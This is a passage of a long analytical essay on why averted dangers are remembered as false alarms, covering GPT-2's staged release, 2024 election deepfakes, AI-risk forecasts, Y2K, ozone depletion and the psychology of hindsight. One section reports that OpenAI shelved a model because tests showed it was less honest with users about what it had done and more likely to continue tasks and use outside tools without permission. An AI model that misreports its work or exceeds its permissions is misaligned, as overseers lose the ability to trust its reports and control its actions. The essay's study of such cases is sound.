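OpenAI also built a detector that recognised about 95% of the full model's text, but it would be of little use on its own. Suppose one message in 1,000 is synthetic, and the detector wrongly flags 5% of human messages. Out of 100,000 messages, it would catch 95 of the 100 synthetic ones and wrongly flag about 5,000 human ones. OpenAI estimated that a working system would need an accuracy of 99.9% to 99.99%.

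The company released the full model anyway, partly because it added little to what was already public. Readers in another Cornell survey gave the 355-million-parameter version a credibility score of 6.07 out of 10, the 774-million version 6.72 and the full one 6.91. Other organisations had also released larger language models since August.

### Whether GPT-2 was a false alarm

After November 2019 anyone could download the full GPT-2 model, so its later history is a better test of the warning than the nine months when OpenAI was withholding it. In December 2024 the Knight First Amendment Institute published *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes*, by the Princeton computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan. It lists GPT-2 and LLaMA, a far more powerful model that Meta released in 2023, among several models whose release prompted fears of a wave of misinformation that never came. Kapoor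 and Narayanan had seen no evidence that anyone had used LLaMA, or any other language model, to persuade voters on a large scale.

Solaiman and her colleagues had already conceded part of this in 2019, writing that threats from less skilled people were "not as immediate as we previously thought". GPT-2 could not reliably produce convincing messages without a person checking them. The team expected the danger to grow once someone offered a text generator that unskilled people could easily use, but could not predict when that would happen.

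People did later misuse stronger models in ways that OpenAI had described. *How much did AI disrupt the year of elections* (2024), a summary by the law firm Gilbert + Tobin of research by the Alan Turing Institute, describes one campaign during the 2024 American election that used AI-enhanced software to create fake profiles on X, which posted messages and then liked and reposted each other's. But this doesn't show that GPT-2 could have run such a network, or that withholding it for nine months prevented one. OpenAI's warning was probably a false alarm about GPT-2 itself, though it was partly right about language models in general, several years early.

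Withholding GPT-2 probably did little harm either, because the delay was short and a smaller version was available throughout. The staged release also gave other laboratories a method to copy. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023) notes that staged release started a debate but still had supporters, and describes how it can fail. In 2022 Stability AI first offered its image generator, Stable Diffusion, only through a hosted service, but someone leaked the model itself 12 days later. GPT-2's staged release also depended on outsiders not publishing their own versions. A student in Munich who had replicated the model decided not to publish his, but a group at Brown University published theirs.

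### Counting deepfakes in 2024

Almost two billion people were due to vote in 2024. In January the World Economic Forum ranked misinformation and disinformation as the most severe short-term global risk, and said that AI was amplifying it. People had expressed very similar fears about deepfakes before the 2020 American election, but those fears had not come true.

Other forecasts were more cautious. In May 2024 the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI, warned that AI could degrade public debate and make it easier to harass people with deepfakes. It had found AI interference in only 19 of 112 national elections since January 2023, according to TechInformed.

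Kapoor and Narayanan examined all 78 cases in WIRED magazine's list of AI uses in the 2024 elections. In 39 cases, they found no intent to deceive. A Californian candidate with laryngitis, for example, openly used a copy of his own voice to talk to voters. The other 39 were deceptive, but Kapoor and Narayanan estimated that anyone could have made similar material without AI for a few hundred dollars at most, by hiring an actor or a video editor.

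Other researchers counted different things. The Turing Institute studied the British, French and European Parliament elections, according to IET's *Researchers find no evidence that AI-generated content impacted recent European elections* (2024), and VICE's *Did AI deepfakes change the 2024 US election* (2024) gives the institute's total. CIVICUS's *Future-Proofing Elections Against Deepfake Disinformation* reports a count by the International Panel on the Information Environment, a scientific body. For *A Nonpartisan Study of Deepfake Activity and Engagement*, Postiglione, Gortner and colleagues collected deepfakes from American social media. A study published by DGAP, the German Council on Foreign Relations, searched news coverage in France.

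| Study | What it counted | Where | Number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kapoor and Narayanan | AI uses on WIRED's list, deceptive or not | Worldwide | 78 |
| Alan Turing Institute | AI-generated items that went viral | Britain, France and the European Parliament | 27 |
| International Panel on the Information Environment | Deceptive election deepfakes | 50 countries | 215 |
| Postiglione and colleagues | Deepfakes on social media, May to December | United States | 231 |
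| DGAP | AI cases in 482 news articles, January to July | France | 14 |

One team found more deepfakes in the United States than another found in 50 countries, so these numbers depend heavily on where researchers looked and what they counted. None is a reliable total, because researchers cannot see most private messages and are most likely to miss the fakes that fool people best.

Counting fakes also does little to measure their effect on votes. Stockwell, in *Written evidence from The Alan Turing Institute (RGE 11)*, told the British Parliament in January 2025 that his team had found no conclusive evidence that AI-generated falsehoods had meaningfully affected any result in 2024. This is good evidence against a large effect, but a small one would be very hard to detect. If a deepfake made one voter in 200 switch sides, the gap between two candidates would change by one percentage point.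 An ordinary poll of 1,000 people has a margin of error of about three points, so it would miss a change that could decide a close race.

### Preparation, low demand and weak persuasion

There is some evidence that precautions kept the number of harmful deepfakes down. The American telecommunications regulator fined the man behind an automated call $6 million for imitating President Biden's voice and telling people in New Hampshire not to vote in the primary. Late in the American campaign, Google and OpenAI stopped their chatbots from answering election questions. *AI-pocalypse Now* (Carr and Köhler, 2024) notes that people quickly exposed the Biden call and a set of deepfakes about Taiwan's outgoing president.

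*Generative Propaganda* (2025) adds that influencers and political consultants often made their use of AI obvious, or used it to promote someone, because they feared legal trouble and damage to their reputations. This challenges the idea that poor technology held them back. But they would have had some of these fears without any warning about 2024. Rules against deceptive automated calls, for instance, were years old.

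Kapoor and Narayanan think there was little unmet demand for misinformation that AI could fill. People seek out claims that fit what they already believe, and crude fakes satisfy them. During the American campaign, someone slowed down a recording of Kamala Harris so that she seemed to slur her words. The News Literacy Project, an American educational group, found that such "cheap fakes" were seven times as common as AI-generated ones. The true ratio may be lower if fact-checkers miss good deepfakes, but deceivers clearly had tools other than AI.

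Kapoor and Narayanan answer the objection that AI makes large numbers of fakes cheap by arguing that the hard part is getting people to see a fake, which AI does not make cheaper. At $300 each, 10,000 fakes would cost $3 million without AI and almost nothing with it, but either way they would compete for the same limited attention, mostly from committed partisans. This argument is strongest in polarised elections where voters already hear plenty from both sides. The Reuters Institute's *Generative AI and elections* accepts that AI content could have more influence where little other information circulates, though it doubts that AI content would work better than other messages there.

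The Turing Institute's data also suggest that three prominent American deepfakes persuaded few people. The ten most influential accounts that shared a fake video of Harris all belonged to prominent right-leaning figures who had shared misleading content before. The researchers concluded that such videos mostly reinforced existing beliefs. In a survey, 48% of Americans said political deepfakes had influenced their choice of candidate, but people are poor judges of what changed their minds, and some respondents may have become more certain about a candidate rather than switched.

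Kapoor and Narayanan found that AI misinformation had much less effect than feared in every country that had voted in 2024, even though those countries had different laws and regulators. Comparisons between countries were important evidence about Y2K, and here too they suggest that preparation was not the main explanation. Some countries may have benefited from precautions taken elsewhere, as with Y2K, since voters in many countries use the same platforms. But even without those precautions, deceivers would have gained little from AI that they could not already get cheaply. The forecast that deepfakes would decide or wreck the 2024 elections was therefore probably a false alarm, although precautions may have prevented some smaller harms.

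The Turing Institute's warning about harassment and a degraded public debate proved more accurate. People made pornographic deepfakes of female British politicians, some of whom said the images made them feel sick. Other harm came from suspicion of AI. Some Americans claimed that Biden's televised address withdrawing from the election was fake. In Britain, a parliamentary candidate's profile picture looked edited, which started rumours that he did not exist and led to online abuse. Stockwell partly blames exaggerated talk about AI for creating the conditions for such theories. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Don't Panic Yet* similarly argues that alarmism about AI and elections could reduce trust in democracy.

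The quiet 2024 elections are limited evidence about later ones, because the tools have improved and people have found other uses for them. In *From Deepfake Scams to Poisoned Chatbots*, Stockwell (2025) describes attempts in 2025 to lower turnout and to corrupt the data that chatbots rely on. Less than a year before the November 2026 American midterms, the Center for Democracy & Technology warned in *CDT is Protecting Elections in the Age of AI* (2025) that people relieved by the 2024 results should not relax too soon. The evidence of weak persuasion is less reassuring about turnout, because keeping someone at home does not require changing their political views.

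### The charge of crying wolf

Critics also accuse people who warn about AI of having wrongly predicted the end of the world. At a New York Times conference in December 2024, the columnist Kevin Roose said AI safety advocates had a "crying wolf problem". He said people were starting to discount the predictions because companies kept releasing systems and the world had not ended.

This charge is hard to support with failed predictions. Around that time, a writer who shares the advocates' concerns asked on Twitter for specific forecasts of AI catastrophe that had already proved wrong. Nobody supplied one that met the writer's high standard. The search was informal, and fewer than 10,000 people saw the request, many of whom followed the writer because they held similar views. But critics had good reason to produce a strong example, and the articles and posts that made the accusation did not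 cite one either.

The best-known warnings about AI either set a date still in the future or set no date. In 2023 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the methods behind modern AI, predicted that AI would become smarter than humans within 5 to 20 years, which cannot be proved wrong until 2043. Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the most pessimistic writers on AI, has repeatedly declined to give a date. This protects him from being proved wrong, but it also gives critics a fair reason for suspicion, since nobody can check a prediction that has no deadline.

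People can call for regulation without predicting disaster, but critics often cite such calls as if they were failed forecasts. Someone who wants a company to test a model before releasing it may think the chance of disaster is 1%, just as people fit smoke alarms in houses they do not expect to burn down. If the model then proves harmless, the request for testing may still have been reasonable.

But a proposed rule does imply a claim about risk, and experience can provide evidence against that claim. In 2023 The Future Society, a non-profit organisation, proposed strict requirements for models trained with at least 10²³ computing operations. It thought such models might threaten humanity's existence if they were seriously misaligned, meaning that they pursued goals their makers did not intend. Meta had already released a model above that threshold for anyone to download. The writer who searched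 for failed predictions considered the proposal a mistake that made it seem more as if people were crying wolf, and conceded that activists on the fringe of the movement had also exaggerated.

Suppose companies had released 100 models of that kind, each with an independent 5% chance of causing a catastrophe. The chance of no catastrophe would be 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 0.6%, so a record without one would be strong evidence against a risk that high. If the chance were 1% for each model, the same record would occur about 37% of the time and would be only weak evidence against that risk. The record is also much weaker evidence about future models that can do things the earlier ones could not.

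The writer proposed a deadline for the movement as a whole, arguing that it would be fair to say the advocates had cried wolf if no AI capable of disempowering humanity appeared within ten years at most.

More recent warnings include dates. In September 2026 Jacob Coxon, who had worked at the AI companies OpenAI and Anthropic, said that AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Evan Hubinger of Anthropic put the chance of extinction within ten years above 10%. In *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, the psychologist Marcus (2026) replied that extinction by 2030 was not a realistic worry, though he accepts that AI has real risks. He argues that people who predict doom have never plausibly explained how machines would kill everyone.

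If humanity survives until 2036, that will be only weak evidence about how high the risk was. For someone who now considers risk estimates of 10% and 1% equally plausible, survival would lower the probability that the higher estimate was right only from 50% to about 48%, because survival is 90% likely under the first estimate and 99% likely under the second. People will still be tempted to treat survival as a refutation of the higher estimate. Forecasts of smaller, earlier steps, such as what AI systems will be able to do by a given year, would provide a much better test.

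Marcus also says the warnings have backfired, because investors put billions more into AI companies whenever someone says the technology could kill everyone. He does not show that the warnings caused the investment. Investors could also see that the products were improving and attracting customers.

### A model that nobody outside could judge

Roose's observation that companies keep releasing systems without disaster applies only to the systems they release. On 28 September 2026 OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) reports that the model fell slightly short on safety.

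Zeff (2026) reports in *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns*, published in The Wall Street Journal, that GPT-6.1 was better than OpenAI's earlier models at writing and at finishing difficult tasks without help. But Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said it was less honest with users than its predecessor about what it had done. She said it was also more likely to continue tasks without asking permission, sometimes using outside tools and services when that might be unsafe.

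OpenAI was worried about what GPT-6.1 itself might do, whereas in 2019 it had worried about what people might do with GPT-2. Outsiders could eventually download GPT-2 and see what happened, but they cannot observe what ordinary users would have experienced with GPT-6.1. The absence of harm from its public use is therefore not evidence of whether it was dangerous. Under Bayes' rule, if a response always works, a quiet outcome leaves the probability of danger unchanged.

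The internal tests are better evidence, and resemble the Y2K tests in which engineers set a computer's clock forward. Internal tests can show that a model deceives people under test conditions, but not how often this would have caused serious damage in use. OpenAI also had an ordinary commercial reason to hold back a product that misreports its work and exceeds its instructions, so the decision does not show that the company expected a catastrophe. The decision is less likely to have been a publicity stunt, because OpenAI gave up launching a model more capable than those it was already selling.

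OpenAI said it would work on making future models safer, so if those models cause no serious harm, that will not show that GPT-6.1 would have been safe. Outsiders could learn more if OpenAI let independent researchers test the shelved model, as it did with the full GPT-2 in 2019, and compare its behaviour with its predecessor's. The public has already used the predecessor, so researchers could check whether the faults they measured in tests had led to harm in practice.

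## How averted dangers come to be remembered as overreactions

In CBS News' *Poll* (2000), based on telephone interviews with 707 American adults on 2 January, 63% credited the lack of Y2K problems to the time and effort spent fixing them, while 32% said the problems had not been serious to begin with. When YouGov asked Americans aged 30 and over about Y2K in January 2024, 68% called it "an exaggerated problem that wasted time and resources", 14% called it a serious problem that people had managed effectively, and 18% were unsure. Among respondents who chose one of the two explanations, the share crediting the work was 66% in the earlier poll and 17% in the later one.

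The two polls don't measure the change exactly, because the questions differed. CBS asked only why so little had gone wrong. YouGov's sceptical option combined exaggeration with waste, and neither of its options suited someone who thought the fault was real but the spending excessive. YouGov also used an online panel, and its youngest respondents had been five years old in 1999. In the survey Quiggin cited in 2004, 63% thought Y2K had been mostly hype, which suggests that either opinion turned within a few years or the wording mattered a great deal all along. But YouGov's result is good evidence that most Americans now remember Y2K as an overreaction.

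Most of YouGov's respondents thought the effort had wasted time and resources, but more approved than disapproved of how companies and the government had handled the problem.

Pollsters have mostly tested what people know about ozone depletion and have rarely asked whether they think the danger was real. Gapminder, a Swedish foundation, found that 75% chose the wrong answer when asked how many ozone-depleting substances countries had phased out since 1987. On another Gapminder question, 78% of a British sample did not know that an international agreement had come only 14 years after the discovery that these substances deplete ozone. Random guessing among the three answers would have produced 67% wrong, so people may have a slight tendency to think governments were slower than they were. In an older American survey described by Skeptical Science, 73% thought the ozone hole contributed at least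 a little to climate change. These respondents confused two environmental problems, but their answer implies that they believed in the hole.

Hannah Kessenich, a researcher at Otago University, told the Natural History Museum (2023) that most major communications about ozone had given the public the impression that "the issue has been solved". People with that impression accept that the problem existed. The claim that the public now regards ozone depletion as a false alarm rests on anecdotes, such as Matt Walsh's tweet and the critic whom Tabarrok answered. The broader claim that people generally forget averted dangers is supported by one fairly good American poll about a single case.

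### Why ozone depletion left a stronger record

The table compares the cases on six features that might affect how people remember them. The last column lists groups with a motive to call the danger false, whether or not they acted on it.

| Case | Visible damage before the main response | Fixed date | Identifiable fix | Measurable counterfactual | Public record of the work | Who gained from calling the danger false |
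|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Y2K | Hardly any | Yes | Yes, but spread over countless systems | Partly, from clock tests and comparisons between countries | Scattered, and much of it private | Nobody obvious |
| Ozone depletion | Yes, the Antarctic hole | No | Yes, a ban on CFCs | Yes, from models checked against measurements | Yes, and still growing | Makers of CFCs, until the late 1980s |
| Recombinant DNA | None | No | Containment | Yes, once laboratories dropped most precautions | Yes | Biologists who wanted to get on with their work |
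| Grey goo | None | No | None, since nobody had built anything | No | Hardly any work to record | Promoters of ordinary nanotechnology |
| Swine flu, 1976 | One outbreak, at Fort Dix | Roughly, the next flu season | A vaccine | Yes, from places with little vaccination | Yes | Nobody obvious |
| Leaded petrol | Yes, workers' deaths | No | Removing the lead | Yes, from lead levels in blood | Yes, read mainly by specialists | Companies that made or sold the additive |
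| GPT-2 | None | No | Delayed release | Partly, after the full release | Yes | Developers who wanted to publish models freely |
| Election deepfakes, 2024 | A few fakes | Yes, each election day | No single one | Partly, from comparisons between countries | Incomplete counts of fakes | AI and social media companies |

Ozone depletion differs from Y2K mainly because people could see the ozone hole before the Montreal Protocol, so nobody had to take the danger entirely on trust. The hole also returns every spring, which gives journalists an occasion to credit the treaty. For example, Axios' *Ozone layer on track for full recovery after UN treaty "success story"* (2025) reported that the 2025 hole was small and that American agencies judged the treaty to be driving the recovery. In Scientific American's *The Ozone Hole Is Steadily Shrinking because of Global Efforts*, the atmospheric chemist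 A. R. Ravishankara calls the present monitoring the "accountability phase" of the treaty.

Y2K left no such yearly reminder, and the record of failures was poor even at the time. Anthony Finkelstein, a British computer scientist, complains in the BBC's *How the UK coped with the millennium bug 15 years ago* that nobody looked at "the background level of systems falling over". If 1,000 payroll systems failed in an ordinary January and 1,100 failed in January 2000, the date fault would account for only about 100 of them. Without the ordinary figure, a list of failures can't show how well the repairs worked. Companies may have made the record worse by keeping failures to themselves for commercial reasons. A reader guessed this in the comments on I, Cringely's *Remembering Y2K* (2009), and it fits the Senate committee's complaint that companies disclosed as little as they could.

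Ordinary people also helped save the ozone layer. In the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Interview with Susan Solomon* (2023), Solomon recalls that an early forecast of a few per cent less ozone in a hundred years was enough to turn shoppers away from CFC sprays. Their choice destroyed the American market for the sprays and gave manufacturers a reason to look for substitutes. Someone who changed deodorant in 1975 can remember taking part in the response. By contrast, 61% of CBS's respondents had done nothing to prepare for Y2K, and only 18% in YouGov's poll remembered updating their computer.

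These explanations are plausible, but the two cases differ in too many ways to show which difference matters. The other cases help a little. The ozone warning kept its reputation even though an industry had a strong motive to deny the danger, while the Y2K warning lost its reputation without any such industry, so organised denial can't be the main reason for the contrast. Recombinant DNA doesn't fit the prevention paradox well. There was no visible damage, and most of the special containment for ordinary gene splicing turned out to be unnecessary, yet many people remember Asilomar as a success, so a quiet outcome can help a response's reputation as well as hurt it. The scientists who organised Asilomar also wrote much of its history, and the precautions cost the public almost nothing.

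### Hindsight, outcomes and near misses

Psychologists have found several errors that could lead people to remember the response to an averted harm as an overreaction. The oldest finding comes from Baruch Fischhoff, who in 1975 gave people short accounts of obscure events, including a war in 1814 between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal. One group estimated the probability of each of four possible endings without knowing what had happened. Four other groups made the same estimates after each was told that a different ending was the true one. People who had not been told the ending put the probability of a British victory at about 34%, while those told that the British had won put it at about 57%.

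In further experiments, Fischhoff asked people who knew the ending to answer as if they didn't know it, or as strangers who didn't know it would answer. Their estimates of its likelihood were still too high. This effect is called hindsight bias. Once people know an outcome, they think it was more predictable than it was, and they don't notice that knowing it has changed their judgement.

Hindsight bias would make Y2K's quiet New Year seem to have been obvious all along, and the people who worried seem foolish. Pease and three colleagues tested this directly in a short 2003 paper. They asked people before 1 January 2000 how likely Y2K problems were, and afterwards asked them to recall their answers. People remembered expecting less trouble than they had predicted. The polls are consistent with this, though they asked different questions of different people. In Gallup's *Public Skepticism About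 Extent of Y2K Computer Problems Proves Accurate* (2000), 37% of Americans interviewed on 28 December thought major disruption was likely. Five days later, only 16% told CBS that they had been very or somewhat worried about serious problems.

Gallup's headline contains a related mistake. The public correctly predicted a fairly quiet New Year, but that prediction was about a world in which people had done the repairs. Less than four months before the date, Gallup (1999) found that most Americans expected minor problems at worst and that confidence in the preparations was widespread. The outcome therefore did not vindicate anyone who thought the preparations unnecessary.

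Hindsight bias is well established but usually modest. A 1991 review by Jay Christensen-Szalanski and Cynthia Willham combined 122 studies and found a small average effect, and a weaker one when people learned that something had not happened, as they do when a danger is averted. The bias probably contributes to how people remember Y2K, but it looks too weak to explain a majority of 68%.

Outcome bias is the tendency to judge a decision by its result when the result depended partly on luck. Jonathan Baron and John Hershey demonstrated it in 1988 in a series of experiments on students. In one case, a surgeon decided to operate on a 55-year-old man with heart disease. The operation would relieve his pain and add about five years to his life expectancy, but 8% of patients died from it. Everyone received the same information about the risk, and only the ending varied. Students rated the decision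 better when the man lived than when he died. A 2023 replication with 692 people recruited online found a larger effect than the original. The effect appeared even among participants who said outcomes should not count.

On its own, outcome bias should work against the prevention paradox, although people often cite it as a cause. A quiet New Year was a good result, so outcome bias should make the managers who paid for Y2K repairs look wise. It may explain why YouGov's respondents approved of the handling of Y2K while calling it wasteful. Outcome bias damages the reputations of people who ordered a response when the response itself causes visible harm. In 1976 the only harm most Americans saw in the swine flu episode came from the vaccine, and the decision to vaccinate would have looked much better if the same quiet winter had passed without any cases of paralysis.

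Research on near misses is closest to the paradox. In 2008 Robin Dillon and Catherine Tinsley asked students and NASA staff to rate a manager who had cut corners on an unmanned space mission. In one version the mission succeeded, in another it failed, and in a third only luck saved it. Participants rated the lucky manager about as highly as the successful one and well above the one whose mission failed, although all three had made the same decisions.

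In another experiment, participants controlled a rover on Mars and had to decide whether to drive it through a dust storm, with a 40% chance of catastrophic damage to its wheels. Some learned that the rover had already driven through similar storms unharmed. About three-quarters of them chose to drive, compared with roughly one in eight of the others. Both groups knew the risk was 40%, so the earlier escapes had apparently made it feel less dangerous.

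In later work on hurricanes, Dillon, Tinsley and Matthew Cronin found in 2011 that people who heard that a house had escaped damage in earlier storms were less likely to buy flood insurance for it or to evacuate. This was true of people with a professional interest in disasters as well as the general public. The following year, the three reported that people became more cautious when a description made clear how nearly the disaster had happened. The researchers distinguished "resilient" near misses, which people remember as disasters that did not happen, from "vulnerable" ones, which they remember as disasters that almost did.

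The distinction fits the contrast between Y2K and ozone depletion. Quiet streets on New Year's Day looked like evidence of resilience, while the Antarctic hole showed how much worse things could have become. But these experiments all concerned lucky escapes, mostly in imaginary situations with nothing at stake. Someone who escapes because of hard work has better reason to feel safe, as long as the work continues. The experiments show that people too readily take survival as a sign of safety, but they don't establish that people overlook those who made them safe.

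The wording people use may matter too. After an accident, they tend to think "if only someone had checked". After a quiet outcome, a sceptic is more likely to think "even if nobody had done anything, it would have been fine". In experiments, people who had "if only" thoughts about an earlier event judged it more of a cause of the outcome, and those who had "even if" thoughts judged it less of one. The "even if" thought is sometimes correct, as it was for the 1976 vaccine.

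### Credit inside organisations

*Nobody Ever Gets Credit for Fixing Problems that Never Happened*, a 2001 article by Nelson Repenning and John Sterman, who study management at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, explains why companies abandon methods of improvement that work. Dropping them brings an immediate gain, and the harm comes later. For example, a maintenance crew might spend 30 hours a week mending broken pumps and 10 replacing worn seals before they leak. If the manager moves the 10 hours to mending, the crew repairs a third more pumps that week, and everyone can see the gain. Some months later more pumps begin to break, which puts the crew under more pressure and leaves no time to go back to replacing seals.

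Repenning and Sterman call this the capability trap. The manager who starts it looks effective at first, but trying to escape it initially makes a manager look worse, because the crew mends fewer pumps while it catches up on the seals. Managers also notice who stays late to deal with a crisis, and tend to blame poor results on lazy workers when the cause is neglected equipment. The article describes DuPont's chemical plants, which in the early 1990s spent more on maintenance than the industry's leaders but had less reliable equipment, because so much of the work was emergency repairs.

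The evidence consists of case studies at companies in several industries and a model that reproduces the pattern. It explains well how prevention can be neglected, but the researchers did not measure how much credit preventers received compared with people who dealt with crises. The benefits of prevention are also easier to see in factories than in most settings. Pumps fail repeatedly, so a company that persists with prevention will eventually see fewer failures, whereas Y2K came only once.

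Quiggin, by contrast, thinks fear of blame made managers spend too much on preventing Y2K failures. Both accounts can be right if managers' choices depend on who is watching. Few people notice a worn seal, and nobody can say which week it will leak. But customers and lawyers knew the date of Y2K in advance, so a failure would have been easy to trace to whoever had decided to delay the repairs.

A case from New Zealand suggests that warnings are easier to ignore when the timing of the danger is uncertain. Day and Dennis, a marketing professor and a management consultant, describe a 2015 project in which Dennis's team warned that a pandemic could disrupt the country's supply chains. Two large companies commissioned the study, and the published report recommended cheap precautions. Neither the government nor business had made any noticeable change when Covid-19 arrived five years later. Day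 and Dennis call this "the paradox of preparedness", which is easily confused with the "preparedness paradox", another name for the prevention paradox. They mean that credible warnings with uncertain timing usually lead to no action, so their subject is ignored warnings. They were also describing a failure to heed their own advice, and they do not show how much the precautions would have helped.

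Even a manager who prevented a problem might be paid for the work but not credited with it. Nick Haddock, who prepared the insurer Royal Sun Alliance's computers for the year 2000, told The Spectator (2019) that on New Year's Eve the company "paid us vast sums of money to watch nothing happen".

### Extreme forecasts, unseen repairs and interested doubt

How people remember a danger also depends on which forecasts they keep repeating. In *Fears over the access to information post Y2K*, the Information Commissioner's Office, Britain's data protection regulator, recalls talk of planes dropping from the skies and banking systems collapsing. Above this it prints Tony Blair's January 1999 advice to business leaders to avoid complacency and finish sorting out their systems. Blair's advice would not have seemed ridiculous in 2000. The Saturday Evening Post's *5 disasters that never happened* (2021)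 mentions people stockpiling water and guns, and places Y2K next to the fear that the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator near Geneva, would create a black hole. The two quiet outcomes had little in common, because people repaired computer systems before 2000, while nobody repaired the collider to prevent a black hole.

YouGov's poll offers some evidence that people remember more alarm than they felt. Only 32% recalled being concerned themselves, but 72% recalled that most other people had been. Many respondents must therefore have been wrong about their neighbours or about themselves. An Associated Press survey in December 1999 found that only 5% expected major problems, though 69% expected at least minor ones. That suggests widespread mild concern, which people may later have remembered as panic in others. A better test would ask people what experts predicted and compare their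 answers with the actual forecasts, but none of these pollsters did that.

The repairs were almost invisible, because software companies sent out corrections and programmers changed code that customers never saw. Later projects, such as an oral history Columbia Engineering published by people who had done the work, improved the record but mostly reach readers who are already interested. In 2021 Britain's National Preparedness Commission published a report that, according to Resilience First (2021), disputed the "popular belief" that experts had misjudged and exaggerated the problem. The commission exists to promote preparedness, so it has an obvious interest in that conclusion, but it is right that the fault was real.

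If people forget a danger because they never saw the work that averted it, those closer to the work should remember it differently. In YouGov's poll, 25% of people who had been concerned about Y2K thought it was a serious problem that people had managed effectively, compared with 9% of those who had not been concerned. Concerned people may have known more about the repairs, or they may have wanted to believe that their worry was justified. In both groups, though, far more people called the problem exaggerated.

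Interested parties have sometimes deliberately spread doubt. Works in Progress' *How we fixed the ozone layer* notes that many industrial companies tried to discredit Molina and Rowland. In *Merchants of Doubt* (2010), the historians Naomi Oreskes and Erik Conway describe how the aerosol industry brought over a British professor, Richard Scorer, to tour the United States in 1975 and dismiss the theory as a scare story. They trace the later claims about volcanoes to a small group of political opponents of regulation. There is strong evidence that these people tried to spread doubt, but little that they changed how the public remembers ozone depletion. They also campaigned mostly before the ozone layer began to recover, when they could still hope to stop the ban. With Y2K, the people who stood to profit were mostly selling repairs, and after the date passed, their profits gave the public a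 reason to suspect that the danger had been invented.

### A dispute on LessWrong in 2026

*The World Keeps Getting Saved and You Don't Notice* (Bogoed, 2026) is a post on LessWrong, a forum whose members often discuss risks from AI. Bogoed argues that Y2K did not become a disaster because people spent many lifetimes of working hours on it, and that those who now call it overblown are "looking at a thing that was prevented and concluding it was never real". Bogoed thinks people notice events and overlook non-events, so they see the world after a successful response as normal.

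A commenter asked how anyone could know that the examples were real. Falling road deaths are evidence that car safety measures work in general, even if they do not prove that a particular one does. If a few organisations had suffered Y2K disasters, the commenter could have estimated what the others had avoided. But if none did, the problem might have been overblown and the money wasted. This is a good question, and the post had not answered it. The sceptics' best evidence about Y2K is that those who did not prepare also avoided disaster, and Bogoed's argument applies equally well to a danger that never existed.

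Bogoed replied that the claim had been poorly phrased and was aimed at people who say the ozone hole was never real. Bogoed took no position on whether the response to Y2K had matched the risk. This makes the claim much narrower. Someone can call Y2K overblown while accepting that the fault was real, as Quiggin does, and YouGov's respondents may have meant the same.

The commenter who replied also suggested estimating what would have happened by studying comparable failures, such as the CrowdStrike outage of July 2024, when a faulty security update crashed computers around the world and disrupted airlines and hospitals. That outage shows that a software fault can cause widespread harm, but it is a poor model of Y2K. A single update broke millions of similar machines at once in a more connected world, whereas date faults differed from one system to the next. Another commenter had a better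 answer, imagining an engineer who tells the board that the code failed when the clock was set forward. Engineers did run such tests, and the results do not depend on how quiet the New Year was.

One reader, playing devil's advocate, cited Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer who in 1983 dismissed a computer warning of incoming American missiles and may have prevented a nuclear war by doing so. The reader also argued that heavy regulation of nuclear power, aviation and medical technology holds people back in ways they cannot imagine. The examples are only assertions, but the logic is sound. If a rule stops a useful invention, nobody sees the people it would have helped, so the harm from too much caution, which Bogoed's post leaves out, can be as invisible as the benefits of successful caution.

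Bogoed also extends the argument to AI. Some people see chatbots behave well, for instance by refusing to give out bomb recipes, and conclude that aligning AI with human wishes was never a serious problem. Bogoed answers that chatbots behave well because of human effort. This can be tested fairly directly, unlike the effect of the Y2K repairs, because a developer can give the same requests to a version of the model without the safety training. If that version supplies the recipes, the training caused the refusals. The comparison would still provide little evidence about whether the same training will control much more capable systems.

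The post ends by urging people who do preventive work to describe the risk, what they did about it, and what would have happened without them. A commenter doubted that most of them could be sure they had made a difference, giving the example of patching an important server a week early. Another warned that people who work for recognition soon start pursuing whatever earns it. A record written before the outcome would partly answer both objections. Kraft's test results are an example, since a sceptic can cite the small number of faulty controllers as easily as the engineers could.

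## Base rates: what the record of past warnings says about AI

Anyone who remembers an averted danger as an overreaction will count it among the warnings that came to nothing. Critics of warnings about AI often appeal to that count. Their argument has two premises and a conclusion:

1. Most past warnings of technological disaster were wrong.
2. Warnings about AI belong in the same group.
3. Therefore warnings about AI are probably wrong.

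The critics take past warnings as a reference class and use the share that came true as a base rate. The method is sound, and insurers use much the same one to set a new driver's premium when they know only the driver's age. But the estimate is only as accurate as the count of earlier cases, and it applies to AI only if AI resembles those cases.

### The argument in 2026

The American political scientist Mueller (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the persistent survival of cosmic alarmism*, starts with the fear after the First World War that another war would wipe out European civilisation. He then cites Hans Morgenthau, a leading scholar of international relations, who said in 1979 that the world was moving "ineluctably" towards nuclear war. After the Cold War, Mueller writes, the alarm shifted to Japan, then China, then terrorism, and to AI once those threats had subsided.

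Other writers make the same point more briefly. CSIS's *AI and Rumors of Impending Doom*, a commentary from an American think tank, describes the fear of AI as one more panic and says all the earlier ones were mistaken. The columnist Pitcher (2026), in *AI alarmism is all too human*, writes that the history of technology is "littered with apocalyptic warnings". Schlott (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Is Scary*, a commentary for the libertarian Cato Institute, draws the hopeful lesson that technology has made lives better.

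Some critics rely on a single comparison, calling AI the new Y2K or comparing it with the pandemic, as *‘AI extinction’ is the new Covid panic* (Lind, 2026) does. One case cannot establish a base rate, and neither of these was a false alarm. The Y2K fault was real and Covid killed millions of people, so anyone who calls either a panic can only be objecting to the scale of the response.

The most careful version is Palladium's *The Lifecycle of an Apocalypse* (2026), a magazine essay that places AI at the end of a "parade of prophecies". The essayist grants that each prediction needs judging on its own reasoning, but thinks that so many similar ones suggest a common cause unrelated to their truth. Popular fear that technology would end civilisation began only after the First World War. Victorian intellectuals had worried that industrial civilisation would collapse when coal ran out, but the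 public took no notice.

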